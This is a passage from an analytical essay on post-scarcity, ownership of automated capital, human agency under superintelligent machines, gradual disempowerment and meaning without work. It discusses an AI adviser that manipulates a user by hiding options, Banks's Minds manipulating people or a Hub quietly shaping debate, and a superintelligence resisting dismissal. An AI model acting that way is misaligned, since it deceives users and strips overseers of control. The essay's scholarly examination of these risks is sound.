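Peter Frase, an American sociologist, imagined a whole society on this pattern in *Four Futures*, a 2011 essay that he later expanded into a book. He described four possible successors to capitalism, which differ in whether resources are abundant and whether society is equal. He calls the future with abundance and equality communism, and the one with abundance and hierarchy rentism. Under rentism, everyone might have a machine like the replicator in *Star Trek*, which can make any object, but companies own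 the patterns for the objects and charge a licence fee for each copy. People still have to pay for a cup of tea that costs almost nothing to make. Lawyers and guards who enforce the fees do much of the remaining work. Frase saw that rentism has trouble sustaining itself, because people without jobs can't pay licence fees.

In Frase's bleakest future, exterminism, resources are too limited for everyone to live in luxury, and a rich minority no longer needs anyone else's labour. Unlike past employers, who had to keep their workers alive, the rich have no such need and may come to see the poor as a danger.

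Machines that can copy themselves might weaken this kind of ownership. Adrian Bowyer, who started a project to build a self-copying 3D printer, argues that anyone who owned such a machine could make more and sell them, so competition would push the price down to little more than the cost of materials and energy. That would undercut an owner whose only advantage was having the machine first, but not one who could enforce a patent or who controlled the energy. Frase's companies, for example, rely on the police to stop people from doing something that is already technically easy.

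### Who would own the machines

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) examines what could happen to incomes if people go on owning capital much as they do now. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. But if robots can swing the hammers, owners can put more capital to use without more workers. Owners' share of income, historically between 20% and 40% in rich countries, could then climb towards 100%.

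Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. For company shares they estimate well over 0.9, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of them and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Owning an ordinary family house would not help much in a fully automated economy, because a house contributes nothing to a robot factory. They suggest that such an economy might have an income Gini of, say, 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

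The gap could keep growing after that. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 8% a year and the other by 5%, the first family will be about 17 times as rich as the second after a century. Today a poor family can catch up through a well-paid job, and a poor country can grow quickly by equipping its workers with imported machinery. Full automation would remove both ways of catching up. Trammell and Patel therefore favour steep taxes on capital, which governments would have to coordinate because owners can move their investments abroad. They don't think taxing land and other natural resources would be enough, since those resources generate only about 5% of the world's income.

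Some critics doubt that labour will end up earning nothing. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, calls this a "knife-edge" case because it requires either that machines be perfect substitutes for people in every task or that capital keep accumulating for ever. Capital would keep accumulating only if machines always earned enough to cover their loss of value plus the 3% to 5% a year that savers want for waiting. Rapid progress makes this harder, because new machines make old ones obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year, so a chip would have to earn about 35% of its price annually to satisfy a saver who wanted 5%. Albrecht thinks capital owners' share of income could settle at 60% or 70%, and that taxing capital on the way there would hurt workers by leaving them with less equipment.

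Albrecht's warning about taxes deserves attention while wages matter, but it has less force in a world of superintelligent machines. Human work might still earn something there if customers insisted on a human, but Sen's labourers also earned something, and it was not enough to buy the food they needed. A person can live on her wages only if they cover the price of essentials, whatever share of national income goes to labour as a whole.

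Other critics accept the endpoint but ask why it should worry anyone. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it may not matter who owns the robots. He suspects that the real complaint is envy. He also finds it odd to assume that such powerful machines would still obey today's property law. His first argument doesn't show that everyone would get what robots could provide, since many people in the Bengal famine died outside shops that had enough food to feed them.

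Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, is just as relaxed about inequality itself. He writes in *Dos Capital* that he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and freedom from ageing while somebody else owned galaxies. But he points out that people whose labour has no value, and who own no capital, will either live on some form of charity or die. If output came to $1 million per person, a 2% tax would be enough to pay everyone $20,000 a year. He thinks it would be harder to keep a government able and willing to collect the tax once voters no longer matter to the economy or the army. He also thinks Trammell and Patel take for granted that humans, rather than AI systems, would still own the capital.

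### A share or a stipend

Someone who receives $20,000 a year from such a tax has enough today, but whether she can count on it next year depends on who can stop it. Imas raised this worry in conversation with Patel. People now have their own labour to sell. If they lose that and depend on a government cheque for basic needs, he said, it matters a great deal who is in power. He contrasted the cheque with universal basic capital, which would give every citizen shares as personal property. She would then receive dividends as a shareholder.

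Universal basic capital has its own difficulties. Somebody has to choose the shares, and a portfolio of today's leading AI companies could become worthless if a robotics firm overtook them all. Buying a slice of every company on the stock market would spread the risk but miss privately held firms. Trammell told Patel that these account for well under 20% of the value of American companies, excluding very small ones. People might also sell their shares and spend everything. In a world without wages, they would have no way to earn the capital back, and their children would inherit nothing. Trammell and Patel consider a legal limit on how fast people may spend such assets, which would protect the children but give owners somewhat less control over their shares.

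A government could instead hold the capital in common and pay everyone a dividend. Alaska has done this with its oil money since 1982, and many residents came to regard the yearly payment as theirs by right. In 2016 the governor cut it to about half what the usual formula would have paid, because the state had a large budget deficit. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year because the dividend, like other state spending, needs the legislature's approval each time.

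Private property isn't perfectly safe either, since governments have often confiscated it. A right to a share and a revocable stipend therefore differ in degree, depending on how many people would have to agree to stop the payments. A stipend that one owner can cancel is much less secure than one that only a constitutional amendment could end. The security formula can reflect this if "secured" covers only what a person would still have after the provider turned against her. A woman whose stipend buys five times what she needs would then score 0 if she had nothing else, even in a month when the money arrived.

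### Four societies compared

The table compares Anoxistan and three automated societies on the five tests. In the first automated society, a few families own all the machines, and nobody else has a claim on the output. In the second, the same families pay everyone a generous stipend, which the families can cancel at will. In the third, everyone has a legal right to goods and services, and no single owner or official can suspend that right.

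| Test | Anoxistan | A few own the machines | Revocable stipend | Secure free provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No good has a cost | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Everyone easily meets basic needs and many wants | Fails, for lack of air | Only the owners do | Passes while the money comes | Passes |
| Nobody acts from desperation | Fails | Fails | Passes only if nobody has to grovel to keep the money | Passes |
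| Nobody has to work to live | Fails | Fails, and there may be no paid work | Passes while the money comes | Passes |
| Wants match what is available | Fails, since nobody can want less air | Fails for everyone else | Depends on the people | Depends on the people |

Anoxistan and the society of a few owners get almost the same marks for different reasons. Anoxians need more oxygen, and a better machine might provide it. In the other society, the machines could already feed everyone if the owners allowed it. The people without machines might try to keep growing food and mending roofs for one another, and if they kept enough land, they would be no worse off than people are now. But the owners may want the land for solar panels and robot factories, and they could easily outbid everyone else for it.

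The stipend society is the hardest to classify. It fails the needs test if people must be able to meet their needs reliably, as "easily" seems to imply, because one family's bad mood could put thousands of people in the position of Sen's labourers. Judged only by what people ate and wore this year, it would look post-scarce. Secure provision passes every test that depends on how a society distributes its output. It fails the cost test because lakeside houses and evenings with friends still have rival uses, but nobody goes hungry without them.

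### Whether the label should include a good life

A society could pass the needs, desperation and work tests even if its people had no say in how it runs and felt that nothing they did mattered. Some writers would refuse to call it post-scarce. Bookchin valued abundance for the social and cultural life it made possible, and his version of post-scarcity included self-government. A practical reason to agree with him is that people use "post-scarcity" as praise, so a ruler who fed his subjects well could claim the label while denying them everything else. A comfortable prison can also provide food, shelter and medical care without requiring work, but few people would say its inmates have reached the goal Marx or Bookchin had in mind.

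On the other hand, a material label is easier to apply. Observers can check whether people have enough food and whether anyone can cut off the supply. They disagree far more about whether a life has meaning, and people who are content may not want an official to assess theirs. A material label also leaves open the question Keynes and Bostrom raised of whether people would live well once they had solved the economic problem. If a society had to be good in every way to count as post-scarce, the answer would be yes by definition.

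The narrower use of "post-scarcity" seems better, provided that it includes secure access. Secure access involves a small part of agency, since people who can't defend their supply don't really have it. The definition can leave out wider agency, achievement and meaning. A post-scarce society would then be one whose people reliably have what they need without desperation, whether or not they have much to live for.

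### Justice without scarcity

Abundance might settle questions of justice even if it doesn't guarantee a good life. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1751 that rules of property would be useless if nature supplied everyone with everything they could want. Nobody would bother to call an object "mine" if they could easily replace it with one just as good when someone took it. Hume's example was air, which people don't divide into private portions. He thought justice would also lapse under severe scarcity, when a shipwreck or a famine leaves too little for everyone to survive. The American philosopher John Rawls adopted the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he listed moderate scarcity among the "circumstances of justice", the conditions under which people need rules for sharing and are able to follow them.

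Hume's argument works well for particular goods. When a good is free and unlimited, rules about who owns it have no purpose. In Anoxistan, an imaginary country where air is expensive, people would need the same laws about air that we have about money. But machines won't make everything unlimited, so even the richest society would still need fair rules for allocating lakeside houses.

The argument also assumes that abundance comes from nature and that nobody controls access to it, whereas machine-made abundance comes from equipment that somebody owns. In Frase's rentism, copying any object costs almost nothing, but people must pay licence fees to do it, and they have good reason to ask whether those fees are just. Justice also covers more than the division of goods. A man imprisoned for a crime he didn't commit suffers an injustice however well he is fed, and giving everyone else unlimited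 food doesn't correct it.

Hume later imagines creatures living among us who are rational but too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently, out of humanity, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. Rawls similarly included a rough equality of power among his circumstances of justice. If a few people owned all the machines, everyone else might be as weak as Hume's creatures. On his view, they could ask the owners for kindness but could not claim a share as their due. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject Hume's account. Losing the power to resist doesn't seem to weaken a person's claim not to starve when there is plenty of food.

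## Who decides when machines decide better

A secure right to food and housing protects people from whoever owns the machines, but it gives them no say in what the machines do. If machines make better decisions than people, a society might let them decide nearly everything, from a patient's treatment to the national budget. This might make people healthier and richer, but some philosophers would say people had still lost something important.

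### Three kinds of agency

People use "agency" to mean at least three things: running one's own life, making a difference in the world, and governing together with others. A person can have some of these without the others. A nurse in a dictatorship may arrange her private life as she pleases and save patients every week, yet have no say in the laws. A citizen of a large democracy has a say, but her vote will probably never decide an election. A rich idler may do what he likes all day without anything depending on it.

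Superintelligent machines could make it easier to run one's own life. Someone who didn't need a job and had a machine adviser to explain every option could live in more ways than almost anyone can today, though she might slip into letting the adviser choose. Making a difference would be harder, since machines could do most of what she might do for others and correct her mistakes. Governing together is also at risk. If machines wrote better laws than any parliament, voters would have a sensible reason to let them, and people could stop governing themselves without anyone seizing power.

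### Raz on running one's own life

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of personal autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He described an autonomous person as part author of his own life. To be autonomous, a person needs the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

Raz uses two stories to explain what he means by adequate options. In one, a man has fallen into a pit and will stay there for the rest of his life. He has enough food and doesn't suffer, but he can decide only things like whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear. In the other, a woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. A wrong choice could kill her, and she never has time to think about anything except escape. Raz denies that either is autonomous,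 because the man has only trivial choices and the woman can pursue only survival.

A society that machines ran well would free people who live like the hunted woman, but it might still build a comfortable version of the pit. A man who could choose only among ten million films would have far more options than the man in the pit, but they would all be of one kind and none would shape the rest of his life.

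Independence may be harder to protect than variety. Suppose an AI adviser predicts that a woman would be happier living near her sister. When she asks about flats, it shows her three in her sister's street and leaves out the one by the sea that she would have taken. The adviser has manipulated her, even though she chooses among the three without pressure and may well be happier there.

In the same book, Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. A patient who wants to recover, for example, does better to take the dose her doctor prescribes than to work one out. By that standard, superintelligent machines would have authority over almost everything, but Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Most people would apply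 that exception to marriage but not to drug doses. They would disagree about schools, taxes and war, and a machine's greater accuracy can't settle that disagreement, because it is about how much accuracy matters.

### Pettit's kind master

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, thinks a person's freedom depends on what others could do to her as well as on what they do. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time and the slave has to keep him happy. The slave would count as free if freedom were only the absence of interference. Pettit calls the slave's condition domination, which means that one party can interfere in another's choices at will and the other has no control over it.

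He also thinks people can interfere without dominating. In one of his examples, a man worried about his drinking gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. When he begs for it that evening and she refuses, she doesn't dominate him, because she is following his instructions.

Whether well-behaved machines dominate people depends on who controls them. If the machines are only tools, like thermostats, whoever gives the orders may be a master. If they have their own aims and nobody can overrule them, the machines are the masters, even if they are kind.

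The philosopher Matthew Kramer objects to Pettit's theory with a story about a gentle giant. The giant is so strong and clever that he could rule his community, but he hates the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. The theory seems to imply that the giant makes everyone unfree merely by being able to rule them. Kramer thinks freedom depends on how likely interference is, and the giant is very unlikely to interfere.

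The objection is a good one, because no arrangement can remove every possible threat, and a large enough crowd could always overpower any one person. But it supports the case for the machines only if people can tell that the threat is unlikely to be carried out. Neighbours who watched the giant grow up have some evidence about his character. They would have much weaker evidence about a mind that could predict what they wanted to see and show it to them for decades.

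### How the Culture governs itself

The Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, is probably the best-known picture of people living under kind and vastly superior machines. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) explains its politics. About thirty trillion people live in the Culture, most of them on Orbitals, which are enormous ring-shaped artificial worlds. The most powerful AIs are called Minds. A Mind often runs an Orbital's transport, factories and communications from a central station, the Hub, and every starship has its own Mind. Ships don't need a human crew, and Banks describes the status of the humans aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

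On paper, the Culture's people have a great deal of power. Anyone can propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and everyone who can reasonably claim to be affected, human or machine, has one vote. Before the Culture's war with the Idirans, a religious empire, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral and split off, and many of its people never came back. The Culture has no laws. People who behave badly stop getting invited to parties, and a murderer gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for life to make sure he doesn't kill again. Anyone may leave for another civilisation, but they lose the Culture's technology, and the Contact section, which deals with other societies, monitors them.

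In the Culture, a Hub or another supervising machine usually carries out what the people vote for. Humans take turns as liaison officers but have little executive power. Starship passengers can't vote on much, though any ship will at least pretend to listen if they suggest a detour to watch a supernova. Humans also don't choose their rulers' characters, because other AIs have designed almost all of the Culture's AIs.

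Readers tend to conclude that the Minds are in charge. *Why the Culture Wins* (Heath, 2017) says that a "benevolent technocracy" of AIs makes all the important decisions, and *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes the Minds as governing the worlds people live on. This understates the importance of the referendums, since people vote on whether to go to war. But the Hub that carries out a vote also runs the communications people use to debate it. If the Hub ignored the result or quietly shaped the debate, the liaison officers could do very little.

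The Culture easily meets two of Raz's conditions. Its people are healthy and clever, live for three or four centuries and can take up almost any way of life. Their independence is less certain, because the Minds in the novels sometimes manipulate people to serve their own plans. By Pettit's standard they are not free, since they depend on the goodwill of beings they couldn't resist.

### Yudkowsky's objections

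In *Amputation of Destiny*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects less to the Minds' power than to how little they leave for anyone else to do. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. Four children are supposed to be the heroes of the first book, but Aslan musters the army and defeats the witch, and the story would make more sense if the children led the army. Yudkowsky asks whether people who could have the Culture's health, wealth and freedom without the Minds would still want them around. If they would not, he thinks the Minds are at best a drawback worth accepting.

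He does not want to ban superior intelligence forever. He would rather people grew more intelligent themselves, at a pace they could enjoy, and later decided together what other minds to create. Until then, he thinks a superintelligence should, if possible, have no feelings or personhood, so that it doesn't displace people as the main characters. One reader asked what would happen when the most impatient person on Earth chose to become a Mind immediately, since everyone else would then live in that person's shadow.

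A companion essay, *Free to Optimize*, explains how help can stop a person from making a difference even to her own life. Suppose a powerful AI wants a woman to have at least $1,000,000 and foresees that she will earn $999,750. It gives her $250. She seems to have earned 99.975% of the money. But if it had foreseen that she would do nothing, it would have given her the full million. Another AI gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does, so she ends up with $1,999,750. The two policies are:

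top-up: final wealth = $1,000,000 or her earnings, whichever is larger

flat gift: final wealth = $1,000,000 + her earnings

Under the top-up, earning money makes her no richer unless she earns more than a million, while under the flat gift she keeps every dollar she earns on top of it. Yudkowsky concludes that the AI giving the flat gift helps her far more yet interferes less with her life.

He therefore suggests that a superintelligence should improve the rules of the world and then leave people to use them. People know that gravity makes no exceptions, so they learn how it works and build better aeroplanes rather than pray to it. A reader replied that rules good enough to protect people might be too complicated for anyone to understand, and that living under them would be much like living under an alien mind. This is a serious problem for rules about medicine or crime, where the right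 treatment depends on the details of the case. The flat gift is easier to defend, because a rule such as "everyone gets the same income" is simple and still leaves people to shape the rest of their lives.

### Heath's reading and the defence of the Culture

Joseph Heath, a Canadian philosopher, suspects that nobody in the Culture really decides where it is going. In his account, societies used to compete through their institutions. A culture spread, often by conquest or imitation, if it helped its people grow food, raise armies and collect taxes. Once technology has solved those problems, cultures can compete only on how attractive and contagious they are. The Culture wins because hardly anyone can resist its pleasures, and because Contact remakes other societies in its image. Its people think they are helping the good side win, but Heath argues that an outsider would see a culture copying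 itself. He compares it to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who forcibly absorb everyone they meet.

He explains how a civilisation could have referendums and free choice and still drift in a direction no person or machine had picked. This doesn't show that the direction is bad. Nearly every lasting culture copies itself, and vaccination also spread partly because people who believed in it went abroad to persuade others. A critic of the Culture has to show that its values are mistaken, or that people would reject them if they understood how they came to hold them.

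Defenders of rule by machines can point to what human rulers have done. One reader of *Amputation of Destiny* argued that people who crave glory have destroyed one society after another, so humans need something like the Minds to protect them. A commentator quoted in *The Culture*, a reference article on the novels, praises Banks for giving power to machines that nobody can corrupt. Banks told Strange Horizons that from the beginning the Culture had to be able to prove, not just assert, that its interference generally did good.

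The size of the electorate also helps the defence. A full Orbital might hold 50 billion people. If everyone else voted by tossing a coin, one more vote would have only about a 1 in 280,000 chance of breaking a tie, and the chance would be vastly smaller if opinion leaned even slightly one way. Even without Minds, a citizen would have almost no individual influence, so she gives up less by living under them than it first appears.

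This is a strong case for living in the Culture if the Minds are as good as Banks says. Banks can make them good by writing them that way, but people who built real machines would have to find out whether they were good. The defence also doesn't answer Pettit's complaint, because fifty billion people who hope their government stays kind are in a different position from people who control it together.

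### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also end up ruled by machines that nobody chose to put in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how this might happen without any machine seizing power. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that economies and governments need people. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of national output and consumer spending about 70%, so companies have to attract workers and please customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey without coercion, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep his people fed and educated.

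Suppose AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply. A company that insists on human managers falls behind a rival that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments, so its owners let AI make those decisions too, even if they would rather not. As wages shrink, workers have less to spend and can gain little by striking. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. The companies can lobby against any rule that would slow them down, while AI systems produce more and more of the news and entertainment that shape people's opinions. Each loss of human influence makes the others harder to reverse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process as a series of small, apparently sensible decisions that save time or money.

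An imaginary health ministry shows how sensible it might look to hand decisions to machines. At first, an AI system drafts the budget and thirty officials check it. They overrule it on a tenth of the items, but a review finds that most of their changes left patients worse off, so the ministry keeps only five of the officials. Twenty years later, the last official who ever drew up a budget retires. Her successors approve drafts they can't assess, although the minister still signs the budget and voters can still throw out the minister. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a general pattern in which institutions treat human deliberation as an expensive delay and delegate more, people lose the ability to judge the results, and eventually they can't contest them.

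The patients in this example may be delighted with their care. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet even their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises a related distinction by the philosopher Adam Bales between domination, where AI systems exercise power over people, and disenfranchisement, where the systems play the main part in settling humanity's future. People could be disenfranchised even if AI systems never gave them orders.

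Several objections to this argument have some force. One is that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, as *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI systems, points out. Retired people, for example, can't strike, and they pay less tax than workers, yet rich democracies spend enormous sums on their pensions, partly because they vote.

Oil states provide a rough test of whether governments stop listening to citizens when they don't need their taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries rich in oil tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no sign that oil had made them less democratic. Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy. But oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices, so the comparison may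 understate the danger from machines that could do those jobs too.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Mass unemployment might lead to strikes or bans long before people lost control. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts, but it matters less once superintelligent machines exist.

Another possible reply is that loyal AI advisers would warn people in time. They might even help rival companies and countries agree on limits that none dares to adopt alone. A warning alone wouldn't be enough, because a company can know it is in a harmful race and still lose by dropping out. Kulveit and colleagues accept that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Their argument is more convincing as an account of how people could lose control than as a prediction that they will.

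### Studies of people handing over judgement

Today's AI systems give some evidence about how readily people let machines judge for them. The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations the public had with Claude, an AI assistant, during one week of December 2025. It looked for conversations that might lead people to false beliefs, to moral judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for this risk on a four-point scale from none to severe.

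Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% in software development. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the AI's words unchanged. The researchers found signs that people had actually acted against their own values in 0.018% of all conversations, or about 270 in the sample. Some of these people later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted.

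In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with at least moderate risk got more approval than average. Their share also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving ratings may have changed.

These figures could be too low, because somebody who regrets following the AI's advice may never come back to say so. They could also be too high, because the AI rater may have called some moderate cases severe. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Sharma and colleagues also did not compare the AI's advice with advice from friends or horoscopes. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the two pairs may have conflicting interests.

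Smaller studies have looked at how using AI affects people's own skills. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of that use. People who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about the task, while those who trusted themselves more reported thinking harder. These answers were self-reported, and the survey can't show whether the trust or the way of thinking came first.

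Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The clinics hadn't assigned patients at random, and a heavier workload might explain part of the fall. Still, the study suggests that experienced people can get worse at a task within months of sharing it with a machine.

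### What would make delegation revocable

One might reply that people keep their agency if they know what they are handing over and can take it back. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "consented guidance", where people authorise an AI system to help them live up to their own goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets their goals. Pettit's drinker consented to his friend's guidance and can have his key back in a day.

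The reply works well for most private decisions. A woman who lets an AI adviser plan her weeks can ignore it for a month and see whether she prefers her life without it. She still knows how to make plans, and nobody else suffers much if she makes bad ones. The main danger is that she never thinks to try this, because people seem to like some of the conversations in which they give up the most judgement.

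Taking back control is much harder for a whole society. Suppose machines run the farms, water supply and hospitals in a city of two million people, and the citizens can legally dismiss them by majority vote at any time. The city stores three weeks of food, but people would need eighteen months to learn to run the farms, so most of them would starve if they dismissed the machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that people can keep their formal authority after losing their real influence, and that the loss is permanent if they have no realistic way to regain it.

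The city could close the gap by storing more food, or by keeping enough people in training to take over within three weeks. It could also dismiss the machines from one farm at a time. But people wouldn't necessarily have to run everything themselves. Most voters today couldn't operate a power grid, but they can dismiss a government because another party is ready to take over and they can see whether the lights stay on. A rival set of machines could be kept ready in the same way. The rivals would need different makers and owners, since two systems built alike might share a fault or work together. People would also need some evidence that hadn't passed through either system, such as water samples they tested themselves.

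People could not force out a superintelligent system that resisted removal, so they would have to make sure it accepted dismissal before they gave it the job. A country might also hesitate to dismiss its machines if its rivals kept theirs, in which case the countries would have to agree to dismiss their machines together.

Practice would give people the best evidence that they could still take over from the machines. A hospital might treat patients without AI for one week a year, and a city might run its water supply without it for a day. If the Polish results are typical, doctors' unaided skills can fade within three months, so a yearly exercise would be too rare. More frequent practice would keep doctors able to work alone, but during it they would miss some tumours that the machine would have caught.

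## What people lose when their work is not needed

People could keep the power to dismiss their machines and still not be needed by anyone. When a bus driver stays in bed on a Monday, forty people wait at the stop. If the buses drive themselves and he has a secure income no lower than his old wage, he can stay in bed every Monday without inconveniencing anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether he has lost something important, and economists have some evidence about how people in similar positions feel.

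### Redundancy outside work

Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and considers it the easier problem. He would address it with a leisure culture that educates people to enjoy hobbies, nature, conversation and the arts. "Deep redundancy", the wider loss of practical reasons for effort, is harder because it extends to parenting, shopping, exercise and study.

A woman without a job might spend her Saturday choosing a sofa and helping her son with fractions. A machine that knew her taste could pick a sofa she would like better than the one she chose, and a machine tutor could explain fractions more clearly and would never lose patience. She could still do both herself, but she would be accepting a worse sofa and giving her son a worse lesson.

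In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Bostrom compared practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, the hard shell that holds its soft parts together. Having to pay the rent and brush our teeth gives our days a shape. He wondered whether people without such needs would become "contented pleasure blobs".

He allows exceptions, including some in parenting, where a machine can't take over because people care who does the task. A boy may want his mother to read the bedtime story even if a machine reads better. Some jobs would survive because customers want a human to do them. Astral Codex Ten mentions religious duties, such as fasting on Yom Kippur, which a robot can't do on someone's behalf. It also mentions the wishes of the dead, such as a grandmother's hope that her descendants would remember her, which only they can fulfill. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, added the wedding speech.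 A best man who reads out an AI's speech may disappoint the couple even if it is better than anything he could have written.

These exceptions may not fill much of a life, since few people give more than one wedding speech a year. They also last only as long as people care who does the task. Greenberg said that a friend still preferred to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, but that she didn't feel this way about all her friends. He wondered whether she would still prefer him a year later.

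### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom accepts that deep redundancy would take away some of what people now value and looks for other things that could make life good. His reply has five layers, each adding something for people who find the previous ones insufficient.

The first is pleasure, which Bostrom thinks people dismiss too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. The second is experience with richer content, such as delight in beautiful music or in understanding a proof. He notes that some religions imagine heaven as the joyful contemplation of God. People might eventually run out of profound truths to discover, but simpler pleasures last longer. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he suggests that a person's 162,330th cup of tea may be no less valuable than one she drank a century earlier.

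The third layer is activity for its own sake, such as dancing or wandering through a wood. The fourth is artificial purpose, where people set themselves goals with rules against shortcuts, as golfers do. The fifth is ties to culture and other people, which Bostrom thinks could provide purposes that nobody had to invent. Suppose Anna cares about Ben, who would love her to learn a song and sing it at his birthday party. A machine could sing it better, but that wouldn't give Ben what he wants, so Anna has a real reason to practise. Traditions can work the same way. If a village sent robots to perform its harvest dance, the villagers would no longer be keeping up the tradition.

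Astral Codex Ten criticizes some versions of this as gimmicky, such as a person vowing to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the friend has somebody to save. The criticism is fair when people adopt a wish only to give someone else a purpose, but it doesn't apply to Ben if he simply loves Anna's voice. The fifth layer therefore depends on how much people would want from one another anyway, and on whether AI companions would reduce that. Bostrom acknowledges that such companions could be more charming than most friends, and that our distaste for the idea may be only a product of our upbringing.

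He also thinks that urgent needs may keep people from noticing quieter reasons for acting. Once nobody was hungry or in pain, people might care more about honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. This is possible, but some of these quieter values could also fade. Astral Codex Ten asks what would happen to religion if a superintelligence worked out which faith was true. Going to church might then feel like a routine obligation.

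Meaning is the hardest part of the problem. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life requires a person to direct herself towards the good in a way that produces something valuable. Bostrom admits that people in deep utopia would fail this test. He replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and offers his own theory of meaning, which doesn't require anyone to produce anything valuable. But most people would say that a doctor who cured hundreds of patients had something that a passionate admirer of medicine lacks. Bostrom can show that the admirer's life has some meaning, but he would need a further argument to show that it has as much as the doctor's.

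### Whether people have a duty to contribute

Bostrom told the podcast *Interesting Times* that young children and healthy retired people already show how well people can live without working. The newsletter The AI Philosopher objects that both groups are part of an exchange. Children can play because adults grow the food and run the water supply, and those adults expect the children to do their share later. Retired people have already done theirs. On this view, someone who only receives is a freeloader. The author remembers a student fraternity where thirty new members had to clear up every night after a dinner for about a hundred people, and anyone who left the work to the others could expect to be shunned.

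Philosophers have had a similar argument about basic income. Rawls wrote in 1988 that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and have no claim on public money. It seems unfair for a surfer to eat well if other people had to work for his dinner, but in a fully automated economy nobody would have. Likewise, if a machine had cleared the tables and washed the dishes, the other students would have had no reason to resent the one who went to the cinema.

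So the duty to contribute mostly disappears when contributing would spare nobody any work. It could survive in two cases. If the machines could suffer, people might be living off their labour much as a freeloader lives off his friends. And if a city wanted some of its people to stay trained so that it could stop using its machines, anyone who refused to take a turn at training would leave that burden to others.

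People value sunsets and their parents' love without having earned either, so the newsletter author's further claim that only what we earn has value goes too far. More plausibly, contributing is good for the people who do it, and they might miss being useful even if nobody could blame them for doing nothing. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, the economist Ioana Marinescu describes a version of this view from the philosopher John Danaher, who argues that losing work threatens people's ability to contribute something of value to others or to exercise their virtues.

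### Frey on what money can't replace

Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), an Oxford economist who studies automation, makes the same point about jobs. If AI makes a society richer, a government can share out the income, and people will probably be more satisfied with their lives. But a job also provides structure, belonging, status and a sense of contribution, which governments can't easily redistribute. A machine could take these away just by being adequate and cheaper than a person. Frey thinks it is worse to lose one's role to a machine that is merely good enough than to an extraordinary one.

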